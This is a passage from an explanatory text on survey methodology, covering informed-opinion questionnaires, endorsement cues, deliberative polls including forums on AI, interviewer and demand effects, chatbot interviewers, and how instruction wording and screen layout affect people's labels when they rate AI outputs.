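The six grades average 5.9 before any text, 6.4 after the short text and 6.3 after the full questionnaire. A few favourable sentences produced much the same average as a long, balanced procedure. The exception is methane from coal beds, which scored half a point higher after the short text than after the full questionnaire, perhaps because the short text described only the benefits. The comparison is rough, since over a quarter of the uninformed sample declined to give a first grade.

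The longer procedure does show why people gave the grades they did, and which drawbacks bothered them. It also seems to work better than focus groups. Ter Mors, Terwel and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of techniques used to collect informed public opinions about CCS*, gave people the same facts in either a focus group or an information-choice questionnaire. The questionnaire produced more consistent, stable and confident opinions, although the focus groups also did reasonably well.

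The list of options also influences the result, even when the facts are balanced. No more than 6.4% of respondents found any one of the six technologies unacceptable, but all six used fossil fuels with carbon capture, so respondents could not say they preferred wind power. A later questionnaire, *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, included two forms of carbon capture alongside wind, biomass, nuclear power and two ways of saving energy.

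### Balanced information on nanotechnology

Surveys in the 2000s found that the few Americans familiar with nanotechnology mostly thought well of it, so it seemed reasonable to expect that others would too once they learned more. Kahan and colleagues tested this in December 2006 with about 1,860 people. Everyone read a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. About 350 of them also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on possible harms, such as particles that might be dangerous to breathe in.

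Over 80% of those who read only the description had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before. The instructions told them to skip any question they were unsure about, but 89% still said whether nanotechnology's risks or benefits would be greater.

The information barely changed the average answer. On a four-point scale, where 4 means that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, the average was 2.66 without the information and 2.65 with it. But the information had opposite effects on people with different values. Individualists, who dislike restrictions on markets and private choice, averaged 2.62 without it and 2.73 with it. Communitarians, who are more suspicious of business and self-interest, averaged 2.70 without it and 2.54 with it.

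Kahan and colleagues call this polarisation, which is a strong word for shifts equivalent to one in nine individualists moving one step up the scale and one in six communitarians moving one step down. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. Even so, the difference between people with hierarchical and egalitarian values was significant only at the 10% level. The direction of the shifts fits the theory, but their size is uncertain.

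The experiment gives better evidence against the idea that information makes people more supportive. Among those who read only the description, 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But those familiar with it also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. More likely, people who take an interest in new technology also worry less about risks in general. *I reject your reality and substitute my own!* (Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel, 2013) similarly reports that more knowledge about CO2 storage hardly improves attitudes to it.

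The choice of examples can sway respondents even when the information is balanced. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes another experiment, in which everyone received the same balanced information but the emphasis on different uses of nanotechnology varied. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and communitarians more risk, while emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Examples in which nanotechnology protects people from something frightening, such as arsenic in drinking water, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier.

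### Endorsements and party cues

Telling respondents who supports a policy also gives them information. In 1995, *The Washington Post* repeated the question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, but told some respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and others that Republicans in Congress did. Democrats and Republicans divided according to who was named, relying on whom they trusted because they still knew nothing about the act itself.

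Relying on a trusted source is sensible for someone with no time to study a bill, but survey researchers need to know whether people still pay attention to the policy once they know who supports it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When students knew which party supported the programme, they followed their own party, and the programme's content made little difference.

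The political scientist John Bullock later reached a different conclusion. He gave people a detailed description of a health-care policy and found that the policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. The amount of detail may partly explain why the studies differed. An ordinary survey question has room for only a sentence or two about the policy, so an endorsement will probably influence answers more there than in Bullock's experiments.

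Experts can have the same effect as politicians. Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment in which invented policy experts made the arguments about nanotechnology. People tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When both sides included experts with values like theirs, the opinions of people with different values moved closer together. Researchers who quote experts in an information text should therefore avoid quoting only business leaders on one side and only environmentalists on the other.

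Leaving names out is usually best when a question is meant to measure opinion on the policy itself. However, this is less realistic if the public will soon hear that one party supports the policy. In that case, researchers can name the party to a random half of the sample and report the results for both halves.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives briefing materials that people from different sides have checked. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, put the questions they agree on to competing experts, and answer the questionnaire again. This takes a weekend or so and lets people ask about things the organisers left out.

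*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes an event that brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed its cost. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had most divided them.

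These changes are much larger than in the nanotechnology experiment, and they brought people's opinions closer together instead of further apart. The difference may be due to talking to opponents, having days instead of minutes, or being able to question experts. The event combined all three, so comparing opinions before and after it can't separate their effects. Because the proposals were chosen for being the most divisive, some of the initial gap between the parties was chance and would have shrunk a little anyway, but chance can't account for a drop of 40 points.

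Kahan and colleagues compared separate groups partly because people who answer the same question before and after receiving information may change their answers to appear open-minded. This is a greater concern with participants who have spent a weekend being encouraged to listen to the other side.

### Public forums on AI

Technology companies have started using deliberative polls to ask how AI should behave. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads, held one on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people discussed 38 proposals by video, while 1,108 others answered both surveys without taking part. Participants' answers changed as follows:

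| | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Favourable opinions rose modestly, but the increase in people who said they had used ChatGPT or something similar is more striking. Some participants presumably tried a chatbot because of the event, and others may have realised that something they already used counted as one. Their later opinions may therefore partly reflect their experience with chatbots, as well as the briefing and discussion.

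Researchers use the comparison group to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. They usually subtract the change in the comparison group from the change among participants, a calculation called a difference in differences. If favourable opinions rose by 4.6 points among participants and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the forum would be 2.6 points.

This comparison works well only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and here they may not have. Of the roughly 4,000 people invited to the forum, 39% took part, whereas 74% of the comparison group answered the second survey. The participants were probably more interested in the subject than the comparison group, because attending meant giving up a weekend rather than just filling in a questionnaire.

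Chang and colleagues also say that their results apply to the general population of each country, which is too strong a claim. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people to recruit for the forum, and only 9% of them took part. Weighting can correct the balance of age, sex and education, but not the other differences between people who volunteered to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who never would.

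Stanford has since held more of these forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. The forum included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only very large differences would be detectable in the Colorado group.

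In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal took part in the project, and outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it.

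The lab's announcement gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how many people held each view or changed their minds. Still, knowing that people would support something if the user approved it is more useful to a company than a simple yes or no. An ordinary survey could ask about that condition, but its designers would have to think of it first.

### Checking an information text

Before using an information text, researchers should show it to experts who disagree with each other. They should ask each expert whether every sentence is true and what the most important missing point is, because a text can mislead by what it omits. Where the experts can't agree, researchers can describe the disagreement in the text. In the Dutch energy survey, respondents read that most experts thought nuclear power would not affect the spread of nuclear weapons, but that some thought it would.

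Comprehension questions, asked after the opinion questions, show whether people took in the text. Dropping everyone who gets them wrong spoils a randomised comparison, because nobody in the uninformed group has read the text and researchers can't remove the same kind of people from that group. They should first compare everyone in both groups, and can then estimate the effect on those who understood the text. If the text raises support by 8 points overall and 80% of readers understood it, the effect among those who understood it is about 10 points (8 divided by 0.8), assuming it had no effect on the rest.

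Researchers need a randomly chosen uninformed group to learn what effect the text had. They should report the "don't know" answers from both groups, because information often reduces them. Suppose that 30% of the uninformed group support a policy, 20% oppose it and 50% don't know, while in the informed group the figures are 48%, 42% and 10%. Support is higher in the informed group as a share of everyone (48% against 30%), but lower as a share of those with an opinion (53% against 60%). A report that gives only one of these comparisons will mislead.

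The last check is to ask both groups again some weeks later, without repeating the information. If the groups differed by 10 points at first and by 4 a month later, 40% of the effect has lasted. A lasting difference is less likely to come from anchoring or a wish to please the researchers. Even if the difference fades, it may still indicate what people would think if they kept hearing about the topic, as they probably would if the government built a CO2 storage site near their town.

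## Interviewers and guesses about what the researcher wants

An information text is the same for everyone who reads it, but interviewers differ in who they are and how they behave. Respondents also guess who is paying for a survey and what the researchers hope to find. These influences need different remedies. Researchers can train interviewers not to sound surprised at an answer, but they have to leave the sponsor's name out of the introduction to keep it from influencing respondents.

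### Who the interviewer is

In 1989, Douglas Wilder, who was black, ran for governor of Virginia against a white opponent. Steven Finkel, Thomas Guterbock and Marian Borg analysed a telephone poll from the campaign in which both black and white interviewers called voters. White voters were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to say they supported Wilder when the interviewer was black. Interviewers in a telephone poll usually call whichever number comes up next, so the black interviewers are unlikely to have simply reached more of his supporters.

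White voters probably hid opposition to Wilder from black interviewers more often than they hid support for him from white ones. The poll alone can't distinguish between the two, but Wilder won by less than half a point after polls had put him well ahead.

An interviewer's characteristics affect answers most when they relate to the question. Emily Kane and Laura Macaulay found that, on some questions about gender inequality, both men and women were more critical of it when a woman interviewed them.

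A bystander can have a similar effect. In 60 villages in Sierra Leone, Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi ran a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to share. People gave 19% more when a white foreigner was present.

Online, respondents may know the researcher only as a name on a consent form. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, cite a study by Ariel White and colleagues that varied the researcher's race and gender in the consent text and found no discernible difference in the results.

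### Interviewer variance

Interviewers also differ in small habits, such as how fast they read and how long they wait after a hesitant answer. Even if the effects of these habits cancel out across a team, they make a survey less precise, because each interviewer's habits affect the answers of everyone they interview. Survey statisticians call this interviewer variance.

Leslie Kish measured it with a quantity called ρ (rho), the share of the variation in answers that comes from which interviewer asked the question. His formula for the loss of precision is:

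design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts, and the design effect is the factor by which the variance of an estimate grows. With 50 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people is then only as precise as a survey of about 505 with no interviewer effect, and the margin of error on a result of 50% rises from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

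On an evenly divided question, a ρ as small as 0.02 means that interviewers' results would have a standard deviation of about 7 points even if each talked to thousands of people. Roughly a third of the interviewers would get results below 43% or above 57%. With only 50 respondents each, chance adds about as much variance again, which is why the total variance is nearly double what chance alone would produce.

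Robert Groves and Lou Magilavy found that ρ averaged about 0.01 in nine US telephone surveys, where supervisors can listen in. It tends to be larger when a question is difficult or open-ended, because interviewers then have more to explain and interpret. Interviewers are therefore likely to affect answers to questions on unfamiliar topics more than answers to most other questions.

Hiring more interviewers and giving each fewer interviews reduces the problem. With 25 interviews each instead of 50, the design effect falls from 1.98 to 1.48. In a split-ballot experiment, every interviewer should ask both versions of the question, so that their habits affect both halves about equally. If each version had its own interviewers, detecting a 10-point difference would require about 770 people per version instead of 390.

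To estimate ρ, researchers have to assign respondents to interviewers at random. Otherwise, an interviewer who works in a rich district will seem to influence answers that reflect the district. The formula also doesn't capture errors that the whole team shares. If every interviewer reads a question about carbon capture in the same doubtful tone, ρ may be zero even though the tone has biased the answers.

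### Standardised and conversational interviewing

The usual way to reduce interviewer variance is to standardise what interviewers do. They read each question exactly as written, and if a respondent asks what a word means, they repeat the question or say "whatever it means to you". In conversational interviewing, they may instead use their own words to make sure the respondent understands the question as the researchers intended.

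Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared the two approaches in 1997. By telephone, 43 people answered questions from US government surveys using descriptions of invented households, so the researchers knew the right answers. When the question clearly fitted the household, nearly everyone answered correctly in both kinds of interview. In more complicated cases, such as whether a floor lamp counts as furniture, accuracy was 28% in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

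In a later study, the same researchers interviewed 227 people twice about their own homes and purchases. Respondents changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was standardised and 22% when it was conversational. The interviewers' explanations presumably account for most of the difference.

These were factual questions with official definitions. When a question asks for an opinion on an unfamiliar bill, an interviewer who explains the bill freely also chooses which considerations the respondent hears, and another interviewer may choose different ones. This risk may be smaller than it sounds, since Brady West and colleagues found that conversational interviewing did not generally increase interviewer variance in Germany. A sensible compromise for opinion questions is to write definitions in advance and let interviewers read them out whenever a respondent seems confused.

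Interviewers also influence answers by how they respond to them. Bishop found that the share of people who take a side depends on whether interviewers accept "don't know" or press for a choice. In a 1956 experiment, Donald Hildum and Roger Brown had telephone interviewers respond to answers on one side of an issue with either "good" or "mm-hmm". Saying "good" pushed later answers towards that side, while "mm-hmm" made no clear difference.

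Tone of voice alone may influence answers less than praise does. Ivo Bischoff and Björn Frank hired an actor to steer players in a laboratory game by how he delivered the instructions, but he failed. Training interviewers not to praise answers is therefore more important than making them all sound alike.

### Answering without an interviewer

People often give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. This can happen even when respondents don't know what the researcher wants, or know that the researcher hopes for the opposite answer. For example, a voter may pretend to favour racial equality when talking to an interviewer who has no hypothesis.

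In 2014, the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its survey panel to answer the same 60 questions either by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points. On the telephone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% online. It is easier to admit to being unhappy with family life when no interviewer is listening, though some of the differences may come from hearing the options instead of reading them.

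Self-completion removes interviewer variance, along with praise, pressure and any reaction to the interviewer's race or sex. Respondents also find it less embarrassing to admit they have no opinion, as in the sealed-box experiment on the environmental clean-up plan. But there is no interviewer who might notice that a respondent has misunderstood the question or stopped paying attention, so for unfamiliar topics researchers have to put the explanation on the screen and test it beforehand.

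### Chatbots as interviewers

AI chatbots could restore some of the conversation at little cost. In 2025, Soubhik Barari and colleagues at NORC, a US research organisation, published a web experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked some respondents to elaborate on open-ended answers. The chatbots also sorted answers into categories during the interview and asked respondents whether the category was right.

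The chatbots drew out more detailed and informative answers, though respondents enjoyed the survey slightly less. The sorting was moderately accurate, but the chatbots assigned some categories wrongly because respondents tended to agree with whatever the chatbots suggested (acquiescence), even without a human interviewer.

Alexander Wuttke and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers more directly by randomly assigning university students to one or the other. Both used the same questionnaire on politics, and the researchers found that the AI interviews produced data of comparable quality. Their study was small, and students are probably more comfortable with chatbots than most people are.

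Neither experiment settles whether a chatbot shifts people's opinions on a topic they have never considered. If one chatbot interviews everybody, researchers cannot compare interviewers, and any habit the chatbot has biases the whole survey. Researchers can detect some of this bias by randomly assigning respondents to several chatbots or sets of instructions. They should also ask the opinion question before the chatbot probes, because each follow-up question may raise a consideration the respondent would not have thought of.

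### Guessing the purpose of a study

Respondents also look for clues to what a study is about. Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz asked people to explain a mass murder described in a newspaper report. People wrote more about the killer's character when the questionnaire's letterhead named an "Institute for Personality Research", and more about his circumstances when it named an "Institute for Social Research".

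These people may only have been trying to give a relevant answer. A demand effect, in which people's guesses about what the researcher hopes to find change their answers, is more worrying because it can make a false theory look true. Random assignment does not prevent it, since the two versions of a question may give people different ideas about what the researcher wants.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, illustrate this with a dictator game. Suppose people would normally give away $4 out of $10, whether or not the recipient knows that somebody is making the decision. If the version with an informed recipient makes them think the researcher wants generosity, they might give $5. If the other version makes them think the researcher wants selfishness, they might give nothing. The researcher would then report a $5 effect of the recipient's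 knowledge, when the true effect is zero.

### Creating demand effects on purpose

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth propose using deliberate hints to measure how much people's guesses about the researcher's wishes could change their answers. They tell one random group that they expect people to give more than they normally would, and another that they expect people to give less. The average answer without any hint should lie between the averages of the two groups, if people on the whole go along with the researcher's wishes and the deliberate hints are at least as strong as any accidental ones in the original study.

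The same method can set limits on how much a change in wording affects answers. Suppose 58% support a policy under wording A when the researchers say they expect opposition, and 62% when they say they expect support. Under wording B, the figures are 47% and 51%. The true effect of the wording is at least 7 points (58 − 51) and at most 15 points (62 − 47).

de Quidt and colleagues tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 Americans and eleven standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money, making risky investments and pressing keys for pay. The average gap between the two hinted groups was 0.13 standard deviations. On a yes/no question with opinion evenly divided, this would be about 6.5 percentage points, or roughly 3 points in each direction. The largest gap, 0.29, was among people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it.

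They also tried a much blunter message, telling people "You will do us a favor" by giving, investing or working more (or less) than they normally would. The average gap then rose to 0.6 standard deviations, equivalent to about 30 percentage points on an evenly divided question. When the same people did a task before and after such a request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the opposite way. So most people will help a researcher who asks outright, but few surveys accidentally give such a strong hint.

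In the key-pressing task, people worked harder when they earned a cent for every 100 points. With the ordinary hints, the estimated effect of this payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, and with the blunt requests it was between 0.23 and 1.21. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain the whole effect.

Many questionnaires include a statement that there are no right or wrong answers. In the 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues treat this statement as a hint that the researcher wants a sincere answer. According to their model, it should help, but respondents who don't fully believe it will still give some weight to other hints in the questionnaire. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on it to cancel out a loaded introduction.

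### Telling respondents the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested demand effects in experiments closer to opinion surveys. They repeated five well-known designs in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and half read an article emphasising the group's right to free speech. Two others tested whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their party, and whether they are more willing to restrict welfare when a claimant seems lazy rather than unlucky. The last two were about military action against democracies and racial discrimination in hiring.

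Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told a random group of participants something about its purpose, ranging from a vague hint to the full hypothesis. If people want to help researchers, the effect should be larger in this group than among people who were told nothing. They found no such increase. In one survey, they told some people to expect the opposite of the usual result, and that didn't change the outcome either.

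They then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the offer increased the effect by 14 points in the experiment on military action and by about 5 in the welfare experiment. It made no detectable difference in two larger samples from a commercial survey company. Many people apparently did not know how to produce the result the researchers wanted, which is understandable when each person sees only one version of the question.

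Some participants may have guessed the hypothesis, which would inflate the results even in the group that received no hint. To check this, Mummolo and Peterson looked at how people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment behaved in the next. The effect was 6 points larger for them than for other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real and came entirely from people trying to give the researchers what they wanted, it would raise a typical effect from about 18 points to 21.

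Mummolo and Peterson subtracted 3 points from each of 40 published survey effects to see how much the results would change. Four effects changed direction, none of which had been statistically significant, and two others lost their significance. An error of 3 points therefore matters mainly for small effects, such as the 2.8 points by which the wording "the freedom" raised Americans' tolerance of speeches against religion.

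### Did the participants notice?

In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, Gaurav Sood objects that many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants probably never took in the hints about the hypothesis. Afterwards, participants had to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven. About a third of those given no information got it right. In the first survey, vague hints raised this share by 5 or 6 percentage points and explicit statements by 14 to 19. In the commercial samples, most increases were below 10 points.

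If only one person in ten notices a hint, and it moves that person's chance of supporting a policy by 20 percentage points, overall support shifts by 2 points. A study could easily miss a shift that small, even if the people who noticed the hint responded strongly. The 2017 paper by de Quidt and colleagues offers some support for this objection. It reports some evidence that more attentive participants responded more to the blunt requests.

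Other experiments suggest that inattention is only part of the explanation. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, a 2025 preprint with 2,254 participants, reports that explicit hints changed what people believed about the hypothesis but not how they answered.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used obvious hints to find out whether a dishonest experimenter could reverse a well-known result by making opposite requests in the two halves of an experiment. They asked students to "do us a favor" by choosing higher amounts than they normally would (77 students) or lower amounts (79), and made no request of the other 80. Students saw the request in red on the screen and heard it in recorded instructions.

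One such result is that people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. On average, the students would pay $1.87 for a 10% chance of winning $10, which is worth $1, and $6.33 for a 90% chance, which is worth $9. To weaken this pattern, the researchers asked one group to value the lotteries lower and another to value them higher. The first group still offered $1.74 for the small chance, and the second still offered only $6.11 for the large one.

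In larger samples recruited online, the requests again did not reverse any of the established effects, but they did produce an apparent effect in a task where there should have been none. So even weak demand effects can mislead a researcher testing whether something makes no difference, particularly in a large sample.

It isn't clear why the same "favor" moved people so much more in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, but the wording may be part of the reason. Their participants were told, for example, that they should give more to the other person, while Winichakul's students were told only that they should "take a higher action", which is harder to translate into a choice.

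If people ignore hints because they aren't paying attention, they will probably also ignore accidental hints in an ordinary online survey. That makes demand effects less of a concern in these surveys, but inattentive people may also give poor answers. There is less reason to discount demand effects where people concentrate more, such as in a face-to-face interview, a weekend of deliberation or the work of paid raters who know their choices will train an AI system.

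### How large are demand effects?

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 psychology studies in which researchers told participants what to expect. On average, this moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

The results also varied widely. The analysis predicts that a new study could find a shift anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter go against the hypothesis. Demand effects can therefore hide a real result as well as create a false one, and a small average is a poor guide to any particular study.

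de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review of the evidence that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough. They recommend deliberate hints for cases where doubts remain. The reviewers know the subject well, but they are not independent judges, because all three worked on the experiments by de Quidt or Winichakul described above.

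Vesterlund, of the University of Pittsburgh, points out in an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, that most published studies take precautions, which may be one reason they show so little sign of demand effects. Researchers typically show each person only one version of a task, avoid loaded descriptions and keep answers anonymous. The evidence therefore supports careful studies more than careless ones, and it doesn't show that a survey can safely announce its sponsor's views in the introduction.

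### Topics on which people have no view

These experiments mostly used tasks on which people already had preferences or opinions, such as roughly how much money they wanted to keep or what they thought of white supremacists. No one appears to have tested whether demand effects are equally small on topics people have never considered. Mummolo and Peterson warn that some topics may be more vulnerable than others.

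The model by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth gives a reason to expect larger effects. In it, people balance two things: how well an answer fits their own view, and how much it would please the researcher. If the discomfort of departing from one's own view grows with the square of the distance, the best compromise is:

answer given = own view + (b / c)

Here b is the benefit of moving one point in the direction the researcher seems to want, and c measures how quickly the discomfort grows. With b at 0.4 and c at 2, a person's answer moves 0.2 points on a rating scale. If the person cares less about the issue, so that c is 0.5, the same wish to please moves the answer 0.8 points. For someone with no view, c is close to zero, and a very slight wish to please could decide the answer.

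The experiments offer only mixed support for this. The blunt requests had a particularly large effect on how hard people worked when they weren't paid, as one would expect if they had little else to guide them. But the ordinary hints had almost no effect on the same unpaid work. The effects may also be smaller on unfamiliar topics, since people who don't understand a proposal may be unable to tell which answer the researcher would like.

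On unfamiliar topics, a hint may inform people as well as put pressure on them. Someone who hears that researchers expect most people to oppose a bill may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with it. That person would give the same answer in private, because they aren't trying to please anyone. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth acknowledge that their method can fail when a hint changes what people prefer, because the two hinted groups' answers may then no longer fall on either side of the unprompted answer.

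In a direct test, researchers would ask some people about an obscure bill and others about a familiar issue such as gun permits. For each topic, they would tell half the people that they expected support and the other half that they expected opposition. If the hints shifted answers by 6.5 points on the familiar issue and 13 points on the bill, the researchers would need about 1,850 people in each of the four groups, or 7,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two shifts. They could then ask everyone what they thought the bill would do, to see whether the hints had changed people's understanding of it or only their answers.

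## Instructions, question wording and screen layout in the rating of AI outputs

Raters who judge AI outputs may answer the same short question hundreds of times. If its wording or layout influences them, it can affect every judgment, and developers then train a system on the results. Annotation is attaching labels to data, such as marking a reply as harmful or as the better of two. Researchers use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of the collection method on the labels and on models trained on them.

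Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue that the safety of AI depends partly on accurate data about what people want it to do, and that most AI researchers have no training in collecting such data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, report that D'Alonzo and colleagues have argued that modelling preferences is itself survey design.

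### A rating task as a questionnaire

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) print the full instructions they gave to people labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Raters who check AI replies for harmful content make much the same judgment.

The annotators began with a tutorial that defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as anything "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups" that was not hate speech. They then saw example tweets with their correct labels, and could reopen the definitions at any time.

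Cognitive interviews might have exposed a contradiction in these instructions. The definitions make offensive language and hate speech mutually exclusive, yet the tutorial includes a tweet labelled as both. Another example criticizes a sports team's racist name, and the tutorial counts it as offensive because it repeats the name. An annotator who remembers the definitions will therefore use the labels differently from one who remembers the examples.

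The instructions also leave many questions unanswered, such as how many people must take offence and how to tell what a stranger intended. Few annotators will have decided beforehand where rudeness ends and hatred begins, so most have to decide while labelling, much as survey respondents decide what an obscure bill is about while answering a question on it.

Judgments of political neutrality also depend on what comes to mind. A rater who has just read a complaint about employers will probably notice different omissions in a summary of a strike than one who hasn't. Specialist advice raises another problem, because a lay rater may have to choose between two answers about drug interactions without being able to judge their content.

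Some ratings require no opinion. If a user asks for ten names in alphabetical order and one reply lists seven in random order, raters will make the same choice under almost any wording of the question. The same goes for a reply that breaks off mid-sentence. "Which response is better?" can be easy to answer for one pair and require an opinion on something unfamiliar for the next, so high agreement across a dataset may only mean that most pairs were easy.

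### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues tested whether screen layout alone changes how people label tweets. In November and December 2022, they recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples.

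| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Some of these differences could come from the annotators' own habits. In an earlier experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) found that differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same was true here, two groups using an identical layout would typically differ by about 1 percentage point, and rarely by more than 2. Annotators' habits could therefore explain the 1.4-point gap between the two orders of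 the two-screen layout, although Kern and colleagues report it as statistically significant. The gap between 26.8% and 33.5% is much too large to explain this way.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that some people ticked one label and moved on (satisficing), or that seeing both labels together made people exaggerate the difference between them. The contradictory definition may also have contributed, because someone who has read that offensive language excludes hate speech has more reason to tick only one box when both are on the same screen than when each label has its own question.

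To see whether the differences carried over into AI systems, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on each set of labels. They tested the models on labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that people labeled as offensive (or hateful) and its accuracy on the rest. Across the five training sets, it ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

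These differences are modest, and they don't come only from the layouts. Each layout had its own annotators, and no second group used the same layout, so it is unclear how much two models would differ because of the annotators alone. If the models had learned the peculiarities of their layouts, each should also have done best on test labels from its own layout, but this did not happen.

By another measure of accuracy, a model's score depended more on the screen layout used to collect the test labels than on the layout used to collect its training labels. A developer who collects test labels on a single screen for one version of a system and on two screens for the next could therefore mistake the effect of the layout for a change in the system.

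### Order within a task

Jacob Beck and colleagues had found a larger effect of order in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), but Kern and colleagues' summary of that experiment is hard to follow. They report that asking about hate speech first raised the share labeled hate speech and lowered the share labeled offensive language, and that "the converse was true" when the order was switched. In the figures, however, both labels became less common after the switch.

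Slides that Eckman and colleagues presented on the experiment help to explain this. The 1,007 annotators all labelled the same 20 tweets, and many never saw a second question. When hate speech came first, they saw the question about offensive language only if they answered "no". When offensive language came first, they saw the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes". Each tweet therefore ended up in a single category.

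| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech asked first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language asked first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. The 33.8% must be the share who thought a tweet offensive but not hateful. It cannot be everyone who called a tweet offensive, because only those people were asked about hate speech, and a larger share, 39.3%, labelled the tweets as hateful.

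These results suggest that some annotators chose the answer that let them finish a tweet sooner. They used the hate speech label most often when that question came first and a "yes" let them skip the second question, and they chose "neither" most often when the offensive language question came first and a "no" did the same. Survey researchers have long known that some respondents choose answers to avoid follow-up questions. In the later experiment by Kern and colleagues, no answer let annotators skip a question, and the order of the two questions made little difference. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the tweets were also different.

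Rating tasks for AI outputs could easily have the same problem. If raters who mark a reply as harmful must then choose a type of harm and write a justification, they can save work by answering "no" even when the reply is harmful. Asking a follow-up of similar length after either answer removes this incentive.

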